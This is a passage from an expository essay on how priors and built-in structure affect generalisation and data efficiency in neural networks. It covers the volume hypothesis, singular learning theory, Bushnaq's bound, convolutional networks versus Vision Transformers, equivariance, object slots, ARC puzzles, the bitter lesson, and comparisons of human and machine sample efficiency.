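*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extended the comparison to 600 examples and ten classes, far too many to fit by guessing weights. It used networks whose weights are all −1 or 1 and estimated how many settings of the weights give each combination of training and test accuracy. The method changes a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations it has already visited often, so it also reaches very rare ones. The longest run took 645 hours. The table gives test accuracy for the smallest of the three networks, with about 76,000 weights. "Random" means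 the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

For digits, gradient descent's advantage fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that volume matters more as the data increase. They suggest this may reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used much larger training sets and often found that typical low-loss networks generalised as well as carefully trained ones.

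The trend is less clear when measured by errors. With 30 images of digits, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The accuracy gap on digits narrowed partly because both accuracies were approaching 100%.

All these experiments score one sampled network at a time, whereas a Bayesian learner would average the predictions of many. Averaging usually improves accuracy, so even if a trained network does better than a typical random one, that doesn't show it would do better than the average over the full posterior.

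### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how volume affects Bayesian learning. Let V(ε) be the fraction of the prior's volume in which the average loss is within ε of the lowest possible. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

For example, suppose the right answer is always zero and two models each have two weights between −1 and 1. Model A computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a loss of w₁² + w₂². Model B computes w₁w₂x and has a loss of (w₁w₂)². In A both weights must be close to zero, so only 0.008% of settings have a loss below 0.0001. In B either weight can take any value as long as the other is small enough, so 5.6% of settings have a loss that low. The learning coefficient is 1 for A and ½ for B.

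It enters the marginal likelihood through the same reasoning as the mixture bound. Over n observations, a setting whose average loss is within 1/n bits of the best loses at most one bit more than the best in total. Such settings have a combined prior weight of about n^(−λ), so a learner that averages over all settings loses about λ log₂ n bits more than the best one. For large n,

−log₂ P(d) ≈ nL + λ log₂ n

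where L is the best setting's average loss in bits.

In an ordinary statistical model with D weights, λ is D/2, so the second term grows by half a bit per weight each time the data double. With ten million weights and a million observations, it would be about 100 million bits. In a neural network, λ can be much smaller because many changes to the weights leave the function almost unchanged. If λ were 1,000, the second term would be about 20,000 bits. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much data a network needs.

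*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) used related mathematics to calculate how many training examples are enough for a randomly chosen network to generalise if it fits them all. Guess and check agreed with the calculation for networks with two, four and six layers, though these had only linear units.

Watanabe's formula assumes Bayesian learning and unlimited data. His account of generalisation also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, so it would not cover a network that learned to recognise animals from outdoor photographs and was then tested on indoor ones.

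### Bushnaq's bound

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound that does cover such a change. The learner has an even prior over a box in weight space and predicts yes-or-no labels by Bayesian averaging. For any setting w* in the box and any tolerance ε, its expected total log loss over N examples satisfies

loss of the learner ≤ loss of w* + C + Nε

A setting of the weights imitates w* if its log-probabilities are within ε bits of those of w* on every possible input. C is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box whose settings imitate w*, so together these settings have a prior weight of 2^(−C). The proof applies the mixture bound to this region of weight space instead of to a single hypothesis, using the fact that each setting in the region loses at most ε bits more than w* per example.

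Suppose w* has 1,000 weights, of which 600 have no effect and 400 must each stay within a hundredth of their range. Then C is 400 × log₂ 100, or 2,658 bits. With a million examples and ε = 0.001, the tolerance adds 1,000 bits. If halving ε requires one more bit of precision for each of the 400 weights, C rises by 400 bits and Nε falls by 500, so the bound gets slightly tighter. Halving ε again would add 400 bits and save only 250, so the bound would get looser.

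The bound does not depend on how the inputs are distributed, because the imitators must agree with w* on every input. This requirement also makes C larger than the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory, where the networks need to agree only on average. Excluding inputs that will never occur, such as photographs above a certain brightness, can reduce C.

Bushnaq leaves open how to measure C in practice. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured something similar for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 that random weights would closely imitate the model, on average over a dataset. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so the true probability is probably much higher,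 and the method does tend to underestimate it. Even 1.2 billion bits would add only 0.004 bits per token to the bound over 300 billion tokens of text. The same bound would be useless for a model that had to learn from 1,000 examples.

The bound concerns volume in weight space, and its link to program length is still only a conjecture. Bushnaq guesses that a learner with a prior over programs would do nearly as well as one with a prior over weights, apart from a penalty for describing the architecture. This is plausible because a program can simulate a network. Defenders of broad priors need the reverse, that a Bayesian neural network would do nearly as well as any short program that runs within the network's limits of time and memory. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. The proof defines networks loosely enough to include polynomials, for instance, and a uniform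 prior over polynomial coefficients is unlikely to resemble a prior over programs.

The reverse conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for these architectures but had trouble because unused weights can interfere with the computation whatever their values. The attempted proofs also kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than one. If the factor were 10, a 4,000-bit description of objects would take up to 40,000 bits in a network.

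### Training as a search for programs

Other researchers look for programs inside trained networks. The online essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that training succeeds because it is a feasible way to search for simple algorithms built from reusable parts.

The clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Training might use 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or 3,831. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the others rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers found that the network had by then learned to place numbers around a circle and add their angles using trigonometric identities. Storing the answers to the training pairs separately takes about 26,000 bits, and the rule should take far fewer.

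This is good evidence that a network can learn an algorithm nobody gave it. It also shows that training departed from Bayesian sampling, at least for a time. Both solutions fit the training data, so a Bayesian learner whose prior strongly favoured the rule would have predicted the other pairs correctly as soon as it had seen the training set.

The essay presents its thesis as a hypothesis and says the examples do not establish a consistent bias towards simplicity. Critics have pointed out that any function can count as a program, which would make the thesis trivially true. The essay's claim is stronger, since a table of stored answers would not count as the relevant kind of algorithm. But the claim is hard to test without an agreed way to distinguish such an algorithm from a table of stored answers inside a large network.

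It is also unclear whether the favoured programs would be the shortest. Work in singular learning theory suggests that they would also tolerate errors. Suppose a computer misreads each symbol of a program with some small probability p, and these probabilities are the adjustable parameters. If one misreading is enough to spoil the answer, the chance of a wrong answer is proportional to p, and the squared error to p². If it takes two misreadings, the squared error is proportional to p⁴. To keep the squared error below 10⁻⁸, p must be below about 0.0001 for the first program and about 0.01 for the second.

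Suppose the fragile program has 10 symbols and the tolerant one has 15. Treating the symbols separately, the fragile program has a volume of about (10⁻⁴)¹⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰ and the tolerant one (10⁻²)¹⁵ = 10⁻³⁰. The longer program has ten billion times the volume, so a Bayesian learner would favour it. Nobody knows whether ordinary training also favours tolerant programs. Some language models contain "backup heads", components that take over a task when researchers disable the ones that normally do it, which is a hint that it might.

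### What the architecture and the optimiser add

Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why a network with more weights than data generalises at all from the question of how to make it generalise better. Volume is a good answer to the first question, at least for small image tasks, but the architecture and the optimiser both matter for the second.

The architecture determines how many weight settings produce each function. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, to a convolutional network, the average error on images of clothing fell from 2.25% to 1.96%. The most accurate function they found became more probable under both training and Bayesian sampling. A bad architecture can also remove the bias toward simple functions, as in the chaotic deep networks whose prior over functions approaches a uniform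 one. Peleg and Hein found that, with few examples, extra layers made networks found by guessing weights less accurate but did not affect the accuracy of trained ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in a simpler problem, filling in the missing entries of a matrix, guessing instead improves with depth and gets worse with width.

Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD, because wider networks generalised better after training, but width mostly made no difference to guessed networks. The trained networks also kept a greater distance between the examples and the boundary where the answer changes. Training settings can matter too. In one of Mingard and colleagues' experiments, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error on digits from 1.13% to 2.67%, with the same architecture and starting distribution. Making the steps four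 times as large then reduced the error to 2.14%.

Scherlis and Belrose think it unlikely that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They prefer a weaker version of the volume hypothesis, in which training reaches each broad low-loss region roughly in proportion to its volume but does not sample fairly within it. This version fits the evidence better, though Peleg and Hein's results fit it poorly when data are scarce.

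Wilson (2025) argues that neural networks generalise through soft inductive biases, as other flexible models can. This argument does not depend on where the preference for simple solutions comes from. An engineer specifies it explicitly in a penalised polynomial, whereas in a network much of it arises because simple functions leave more weights free and so occupy a larger volume of weight space. SGD adds some more, but only the part that comes from volume belongs to the weight prior.

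Volume therefore resolves much of the original complaint about weight priors, but designers still have little control, because what counts as simple depends on the architecture and few people can predict which functions a given architecture will make likely. The experiments measured simplicity by how repetitive a list of answers was, or by how many inputs lay close to a change of answer. None tested whether a description of persisting objects, or of agents with goals, takes up a large share of a network's weight space.

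## Built-in structure compared with learned structure in experiments

The best way to measure how much a built-in assumption helps is to train two learners that differ only in that assumption. The tests of EMPA and AXIOM could not isolate the effect of built-in assumptions, because the competing systems also learned and planned differently. Better-controlled comparisons exist for assumptions about the layout of images, symmetries such as rotation, and objects.

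### Convolution and the Vision Transformer

A convolutional layer assumes that useful patterns are small and can appear anywhere in an image. With a 3 × 3 filter, a layer that turns one 32 × 32 grid into another has nine weights, because it uses the same nine at every position. A layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels would have 1,024² = 1,048,576. A filter that detects vertical edges in the top left corner also detects them in the bottom right, even if no training image had one there. In Bayesian terms, sharing weights this way is a hard prior, because it gives zero probability to a layer with different filters in different places.

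The Vision Transformer drops most of this assumption. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each photograph into squares and let every square exchange information with every other from the first layer onward. The network learns a vector to mark each square's position, and at the start of training these vectors carry no information about which squares are neighbours.

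Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how much data Vision Transformers need, given that they have less built-in structure than convolutional networks. They trained both kinds of network on random subsets of a private Google collection of 303 million labelled photographs, using the same settings for every subset. One Vision Transformer, which needed slightly less computation than the convolutional network ResNet-50, did much worse than ResNet-50 when both were trained on 9 million photographs, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. On the full collection, Vision Transformers reached a given accuracy with two to four times less computation than convolutional networks. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

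The trained transformers had also learned some of the missing structure. Squares close to each other, or in the same row or column, had similar position vectors, and some of the early attention heads attended mainly to nearby squares. Defenders of broad priors would expect this, but learning it took tens of millions of photographs.

Later work has weakened the claim that convolution is a handicap on large datasets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised convolutional networks and found that, after pretraining on a large dataset, they did as well as or better than Swin Transformers of similar size. Swin Transformers also have some built-in locality, because they restrict attention to local windows. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on a much larger collection, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours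 on Google's chips. The networks kept improving steadily and matched the published results of Vision Transformers with comparable budgets. The 2020 transformers therefore probably led partly because the convolutional networks they were compared with had an older design.

The other half of the 2020 result, that convolution helps when data are scarce, has held up better. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) trained two networks from scratch on pictures of animal faces for which the exact probability of each label is known. The table shows how much each network's average log loss exceeds that of the exact probabilities, converted to bits per image.

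| Training images | ResNet-18 (convolutional) | ViT-B (Vision Transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 40,000 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Suppose a program can describe convolution in 4,000 bits. By the mixture bound, a Bayesian learner with the universal prior would then lose at most 4,000 bits more than the convolutional learner, however long it ran. If the two networks had predicted the images one after another with the losses in the table, the transformer would have lost about 3,800 bits more than ResNet-18 between the 10,000th and 40,000th images alone, and the gap was not closing. So an ordinary transformer trained on this much data does not behave like that Bayesian learner. The comparison is imperfect because ViT-B has about seven times as many weights as ResNet-18.

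Designers can also add locality to a transformer as a preference. *IBiT* (2025) used learned masks that let a Vision Transformer approximate convolution, which made it significantly more accurate on small datasets. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) found substantial gains from a spatial preference when data was limited, even for models with hundreds of millions of weights, but only marginal gains when larger models trained on all of ImageNet, a public set of 1.3 million photographs. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) reports a similar pattern in how closely a network's activity resembles that of the brain's visual areas. Architectures scored very differently on this measure after training on few images, and their scores converged as the number of images grew.

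Locality can also come from the way engineers prepare the training images. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), a small Vision Transformer trained on a medium-sized dataset developed local attention whenever its training included CutMix, and not otherwise. Two other common techniques did not have this effect.

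### Rotation and other symmetries

A network is equivariant to a transformation if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. Suppose a network predicts where a puck on ice will be in one second. If the puck starts at the origin and moves east at 3 metres per second, the right answer is 3 metres east. Rotating the scene by 90 degrees so that the puck moves north changes the right answer to 3 metres north. A network equivariant to rotation that gets the first case right will also get the second right. An ordinary network could predict anything in the second case until it has seen pucks moving north. Convolution is equivariant to shifts.

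*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on simulated scenes of three to ten solid objects that fall and collide. It compared a standard transformer with one of similar design that was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. Each network saw a scene at two moments and predicted the position of every corner of every object at the next moment.

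In the first experiment, data were practically unlimited, and the team varied the amount of computation a thousandfold. The equivariant network's error was about half the standard transformer's at every level of computation. The transformer's error fell roughly as computation to the power −0.27, so halving it would take about 13 times as much computation. The fitted curves put the transformer's error at 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the lowest level and 1.8 times at the highest, but they are too uncertain to show whether the advantage shrinks.

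The second experiment fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of different training examples from about 370 to about 37 million. The advantage of equivariance grew substantially as the data became scarcer. The team then augmented the standard transformer's training data by applying a new random rotation, shift or reflection each time an example came up. When the networks trained on the same examples thousands of times, augmentation made the standard transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one. When they trained on each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the standard transformer still needed extra computation to match the equivariant one.

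Brehmer and colleagues measured computation by counting theoretical operations. Two networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant code ran less efficiently. The equivariant network's advantage in operation count might therefore not shorten training in practice.

Both networks also had objects built in. Half of their attention heads operated only between surfaces of the same object, and the output step moved each object as one rigid piece. In preliminary tests, enforcing rigidity had substantially improved the predictions. The main experiments therefore measure how much geometric symmetry helps a network when the grouping of surfaces into objects is already built in.

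AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, builds structures with a module that is equivariant to rotations and shifts. For AlphaFold 3, the developers replaced that module with a network that is not equivariant and trained it on randomly rotated and shifted structures. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers had found no benefit from equivariance. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, since AlphaFold 3 also generates structures by a different method and covers many more kinds of molecule. But it shows that a leading system can do without this built-in symmetry if its designers put the symmetry into the training data.

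The difference between built-in and learned symmetry is also less sharp in practice than in theory. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how far image networks depart from exact equivariance. Even networks designed to be equivariant were not exactly so, mainly because they represent images on a coarse grid. Model size, the amount of data and the training method could all affect equivariance more than the architecture did. However, every type of network was less equivariant on new images than on its training images.

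A symmetry may also be absent from the problems a learner meets. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trained a network to guide sampling from difficult probability distributions. A scale-equivariant version, which ignored the overall scale of the problem, generalised better to modified problems but performed somewhat worse on the family it was trained on. The suggested explanation is that scale carried useful information within that family, which this version could not learn.

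### Objects and general vision models

Object-centred vision networks describe an image with a small number of vectors called slots. The slots compete for parts of the image, so each should end up describing one object. (AXIOM's slots are simpler, with one colour and one shape each.) The usual alternative, called a dense representation, keeps a separate vector for every small patch of the image.

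Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether slots help a learner recognise new combinations of familiar properties, such as a blue cube after seeing red cubes and blue spheres. The dense features came from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled photographs, and a second network compressed them into slots. DINOv2 describes an image with 256 vectors (98,304 numbers), and the slot network uses 7 vectors (1,792 numbers).

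Another network had to answer questions about artificial scenes using one description or the other. The team kept a fifth of all possible objects out of training and used them for the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on 40,000 images, broken down by how many of the possible objects appeared in those images.

| Scenes and share of objects in training | Two-layer network, dense | Two-layer network, slots | Five-layer network, dense | Five-layer network, slots |
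|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex, 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex, 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| MOVi-C, 80% | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C, 20% | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

Slots helped most when the answering network was small. In the most varied MOVi-C scenes, dense features matched slots with the five-layer network only when all 40,000 images were used. Compressing the dense features into seven vectors by a different method usually lowered the scores, so the advantage of slots did not come just from a shorter description.

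Kapl and colleagues also gave the answering network the true properties of every object. It got nearly everything right on new CLEVRTex objects after training on 80% of the combinations, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20% of them. So even with a perfect division into objects, the network must still learn that colour, shape and size vary independently. Variety in the training data helped more than quantity. Almost every model did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied set as with 40,000 from the next most varied.

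These results may slightly overstate the value of slots, because the slot networks had extra training on unlabelled images from each artificial world and DINOv2 did not.

*Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) found a different result on real photographs. It connected slots and dense features to pretrained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, then trained each combination to answer open-ended questions. With the 7-billion-weight model Vicuna, dense features from DINOv2 scored 63.1% on general questions about photographs, and the best slot methods scored 56.8%. On locating a described object, dense features scored 67.4% and the best slot methods 45.1%.

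According to the abstract, slots did worse in all settings, but the detailed results include exceptions. With the smallest language model, two of three slot methods based on DINOv2 beat its dense features on one visual test, by up to 2.4 percentage points. That fits the finding that slots help small answering networks. Larger language models benefited much more from dense features. On a general test of perception and reasoning, increasing the language model from 3 to 7 billion weights raised the score with dense features from 1,596 to 1,758, while the score with one leading slot method stayed at about 1,370.

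More slots did not solve the problem. To find the cause, Dey and colleagues kept that slot method's division of the image into regions but described each region by the average of its original DINOv2 features. With seven regions, a simple classifier identified the object's category 61.2% of the time from these averages, compared with 49.1% from the slots. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore came from compressing each region into a slot rather than from dividing the image into regions.

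The dense features also contained information about objects, although DINOv2 was not explicitly trained to identify them. A simple classifier could use these features to tell whether two patches belonged to the same object more reliably than the slots' groupings could. The comparison somewhat favours the dense features, because the classifier learned from object outlines drawn by people and the slots did not. Still, it is direct evidence that a general vision network can learn to separate objects without slots.

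The two studies are compatible. Slots reduce the data and computation needed for artificial scenes with a few distinct objects, where seven short vectors can hold most of the relevant information. Photographs contain far more detail, and a capable language model can use the detail that slots discard.

### Image assumptions in abstract puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. François Chollet designed the puzzles around the core knowledge proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which includes knowledge of objects, so they should favour systems with structural priors.

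In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated a million examples of each of 400 puzzles, so that data would not be scarce, and trained a separate network on each puzzle. A Vision Transformer that numbered the pixels in reading order solved only 18% of new examples. In this numbering, the pixel directly below another is 7 places later in a grid 7 pixels wide but 10 places later in a grid 10 pixels wide, so no fixed number of places corresponds to "below". When the team marked the edges of the grid and gave every pixel a row and a column, the network solved 66%.

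Further changes raised it to 75%. One of them used standard software to find objects and gave the network labels showing which object each pixel belonged to. In tests on 100 of the puzzles, these labels contributed less than the other changes, and information about the distance between pixels contributed the most. Without the distance information, the object labels and the remaining change made the network perform worse than before. Li and colleagues conclude that the right inductive biases are critical even when data are plentiful. That is true of their network, which had only three layers and was trained on each example once, but a larger network, or one trained for longer, might have learned the layout by itself.

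In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) returned to the original problem of solving unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples. They trained one network with 18 million weights on 400 puzzles, then briefly trained it further on the examples in each new puzzle. The table shows how its accuracy on 400 new puzzles rose as they added assumptions about images.

| Assumptions | Puzzles solved |
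|---|---|
| Pixels numbered in reading order | 26.8% |
| Rows and columns added | 43.0% |
| Pixels grouped into 2 × 2 patches | 45.4% |
| Random shifts during training | 48.3% |
| Random changes of size during training | 54.5% |

Some of these assumptions are in the architecture, but the last two enter through augmentation and account for 9.1 of the 27.7 percentage points gained. None of these assumptions concerns objects or goals, so the network had to learn any such concepts it used from the puzzles. More built-in structure did not always help. A convolutional network of about the same size solved 47.5%, compared with 54.5% for the transformer.

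Experience with other puzzles helped about as much as the assumptions did. A network that trained only on the examples in each new puzzle, without first seeing the other 400, solved 26.4%. The language models that Hu and colleagues listed for comparison in November 2025 also show the value of experience. A system built on Grok 4, which has 1.7 trillion weights and was trained on text from across the internet, solved 79.6%, compared with 60.4% for a combination of Hu and colleagues' own networks with 73 million weights in total.

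Differences in the data probably explain why the row-and-column result seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that explicit two-dimensional positions gave Vision Transformers no significant benefit. Photographs come in a standard size, so a network can learn once which squares are neighbours, and it has millions of photographs to learn from. ARC grids vary in size, and there are few puzzles to learn from.

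### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in structure is Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton holds that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into AI systems, which helps at first, until general methods overtake these systems by using more computation. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that because the world's complexity is endless, designers should not build in concepts such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. They should build in only methods, such as search and learning, that can discover this complexity.

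The slot experiments support the argument in Sutton's essay. Slots helped small networks with limited data but stopped improving results as the language models grew. The ARC results are also consistent with the essay, since the best score came from a very large general model.

Experiments with convolution and rotation fit Sutton's argument less well. He predicts that built-in knowledge eventually plateaus or even holds back progress, but convolutional networks kept improving up to the largest amounts of computation tested, and the equivariant transformer kept its lead over a thousandfold range. If the price of computation halves every two years, a standard transformer could match the equivariant one's present error at today's price in seven or eight years, but the equivariant transformer would also have improved by then. Brehmer and colleagues caution that they used at most about a millionth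 of the computation used for the biggest language models at the time, so a plateau could still appear.

The difference probably depends on how much necessary information is lost under each assumption. Physics works the same way in every direction, so building this into a network loses nothing the network needs. Seven slots cannot hold everything in a photograph of a busy street, even though the street does contain objects.

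Sutton's strongest point is that building in knowledge takes researchers' time away from making general methods work with more computation. None of the comparisons measured this tradeoff. One example of it is the equivariant transformer, whose code is inefficient, whereas engineers have spent years making the standard transformer run fast.

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, the language researcher Anna Rogers (2026) raises a different objection, that Sutton's argument concerns the knowledge researchers design into a system and overlooks what enters through the data. A chess program can produce unlimited data by playing against itself, but people have to write the text a language model learns from. Developers also adjust the mixture of training text to do well on chosen benchmarks. In September 2025, Sutton said that language models are partly "a way of putting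 in lots of human knowledge" and called it an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson.

This is a good objection to using language models as proof that learners need no human knowledge, but it does not show that the knowledge has to be in the architecture. Rogers argues that a system cannot avoid depending on people when human knowledge is a large part of what it models, as it is for language but not for falling blocks.

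The objection also applies to several of the results on images. Brehmer and colleagues rotated their training scenes, which supplied the same fact about physics that the equivariant design builds in. Hu and colleagues did the same with changes of size. Assumptions supplied through data can be wrong, just as those built into an architecture can. For example, turning handwritten digits upside down during training would teach a network to confuse 6 with 9. DINOv2 learned about objects without labels, but people still shaped its training data. Its developers selected the 142 million training photographs for their resemblance to images in existing curated collections, and people tend to photograph things they already regard as objects.

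## How much of the human advantage in data comes from priors

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model, and people pick up new games much faster than most systems that learn by trial and error. If better priors explain this, building priors into machines looks worthwhile. But people may also get more data than a word count measures, or learn more from each piece of it.

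### Counting the data

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a child has encountered about 100 million words by age 13. The language model Llama 3 (2024) trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is 150,000 times as many. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, and compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for leading models. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, but that is right only for the models trained on the most tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the difference is 50,000-fold.

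Some researchers train models on about as much language as a child hears. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, invite contestants to train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and world knowledge they improved less than models trained on synthetic text. One possible reason is that transcripts leave out what the child was looking at.

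Counting what children see reverses the comparison. The online essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) estimates that each optic nerve has about a million fibres carrying 10 bits a second each, and adds 20% for the second eye. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before age 12, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A collection of 40 trillion tokens, at four bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or one fifteenth as much.

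Patel instead estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data before adulthood. A total of 100 billion is about 260 tokens per waking second, whereas the essay's figure works out to 3 million per waking second. The estimates differ so much because most of what the eye sends is nearly the same as what it sent a moment earlier, and nobody has a good measure of how much data remains without the repetition. Depending on the estimate, a young person has received either 15 times as much data as a large language model or hundreds of times less.

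### Removing familiar cues from a video game

An experiment can avoid this problem by taking away people's prior knowledge and measuring how much slower they become. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew it to hide particular cues. Every version had the same layout and shortest route to the door, and they altered only the game's appearance, except where they changed how ladders or the controls worked.

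They recruited 120 people for each version, and nobody played twice. The players knew only that they had to finish quickly using the arrow keys. The table gives averages, and "states" means the number of different game situations a player visited.

| Version | Minutes | Deaths | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
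| Objects and ladders become plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks, plus decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the object cues hidden together | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

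Rotating the picture so that things fell sideways raised the time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

The pictures helped partly by showing players the goal. In the original, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. The blocks still stood out from the background, so players could tell which places to investigate. The decoys made those places harder to pick out and added more than three minutes to the playing time. Knowing that things that stand out are worth investigating seems to have helped players more than knowing what a key is for.

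When all these cues were missing, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, since those who persisted were presumably better or more patient players.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning agent to check that the redrawn games were not simply harder to see. The full game was too difficult for the learning systems of the time, so they used a smaller one and an agent that gets a bonus for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. The agent needed about 4 million actions. It did no worse without recognisable pictures, distinct objects or clear platforms, but took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute the slowdown to the assumption of visual similarity built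 into the agent's convolutional network.

On an ordinary version of the small game, people needed about 3,000 actions, roughly 1,300 times fewer than the agent. If hiding every cue made them ten times slower there too, they would still need about 130 times fewer actions than the agent. The experiment is good evidence that visual priors reduce the number of actions people need in such games by about a factor of ten, but it doesn't explain the larger remaining gap. Other priors may explain some of it, because even in the hardest version players still knew that things fall, that objects persist and that games have goals.

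These priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### The case for dissolving the gap

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* builds on this experiment. Its main claim is that most comparisons set a person with years of experience against a network that starts with none. A teenager who learns to drive in about 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how things move and what other people are likely to do. On this view, a fair comparison would give the machine a similar head start.

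The essay argues that people learn more from each experience by using a model of the world. A learner that can predict the results of its actions can practise by simulating them. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns to predict how a game will develop, simulates the most promising actions before choosing one, and later re-examines old experience using its improved model. After the equivalent of about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29, on a scale where the human benchmark is 1.

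The average hides large differences between games. The table gives approximate scores.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark in 15 of the 26 games. It did well mostly in games that require quick reactions and give frequent rewards, and badly in games that require long exploration before any reward. This fits the results from the platform game, where people without their usual cues did not know where to explore either. A system with no prior knowledge of objects or agents can apparently match people on two hours of data, but only in games that don't depend on knowing what to look for.

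Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised inside that simulation and became the first system to obtain diamonds, a task that takes thousands of decisions, without acting in the real game. Earlier systems that imitated recorded play did much worse with 100 times as much data. Dreamer 4 also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses and mouse movements. A learner might get most of its knowledge of the world by watching, and need only a little practice to connect that knowledge to its own actions.

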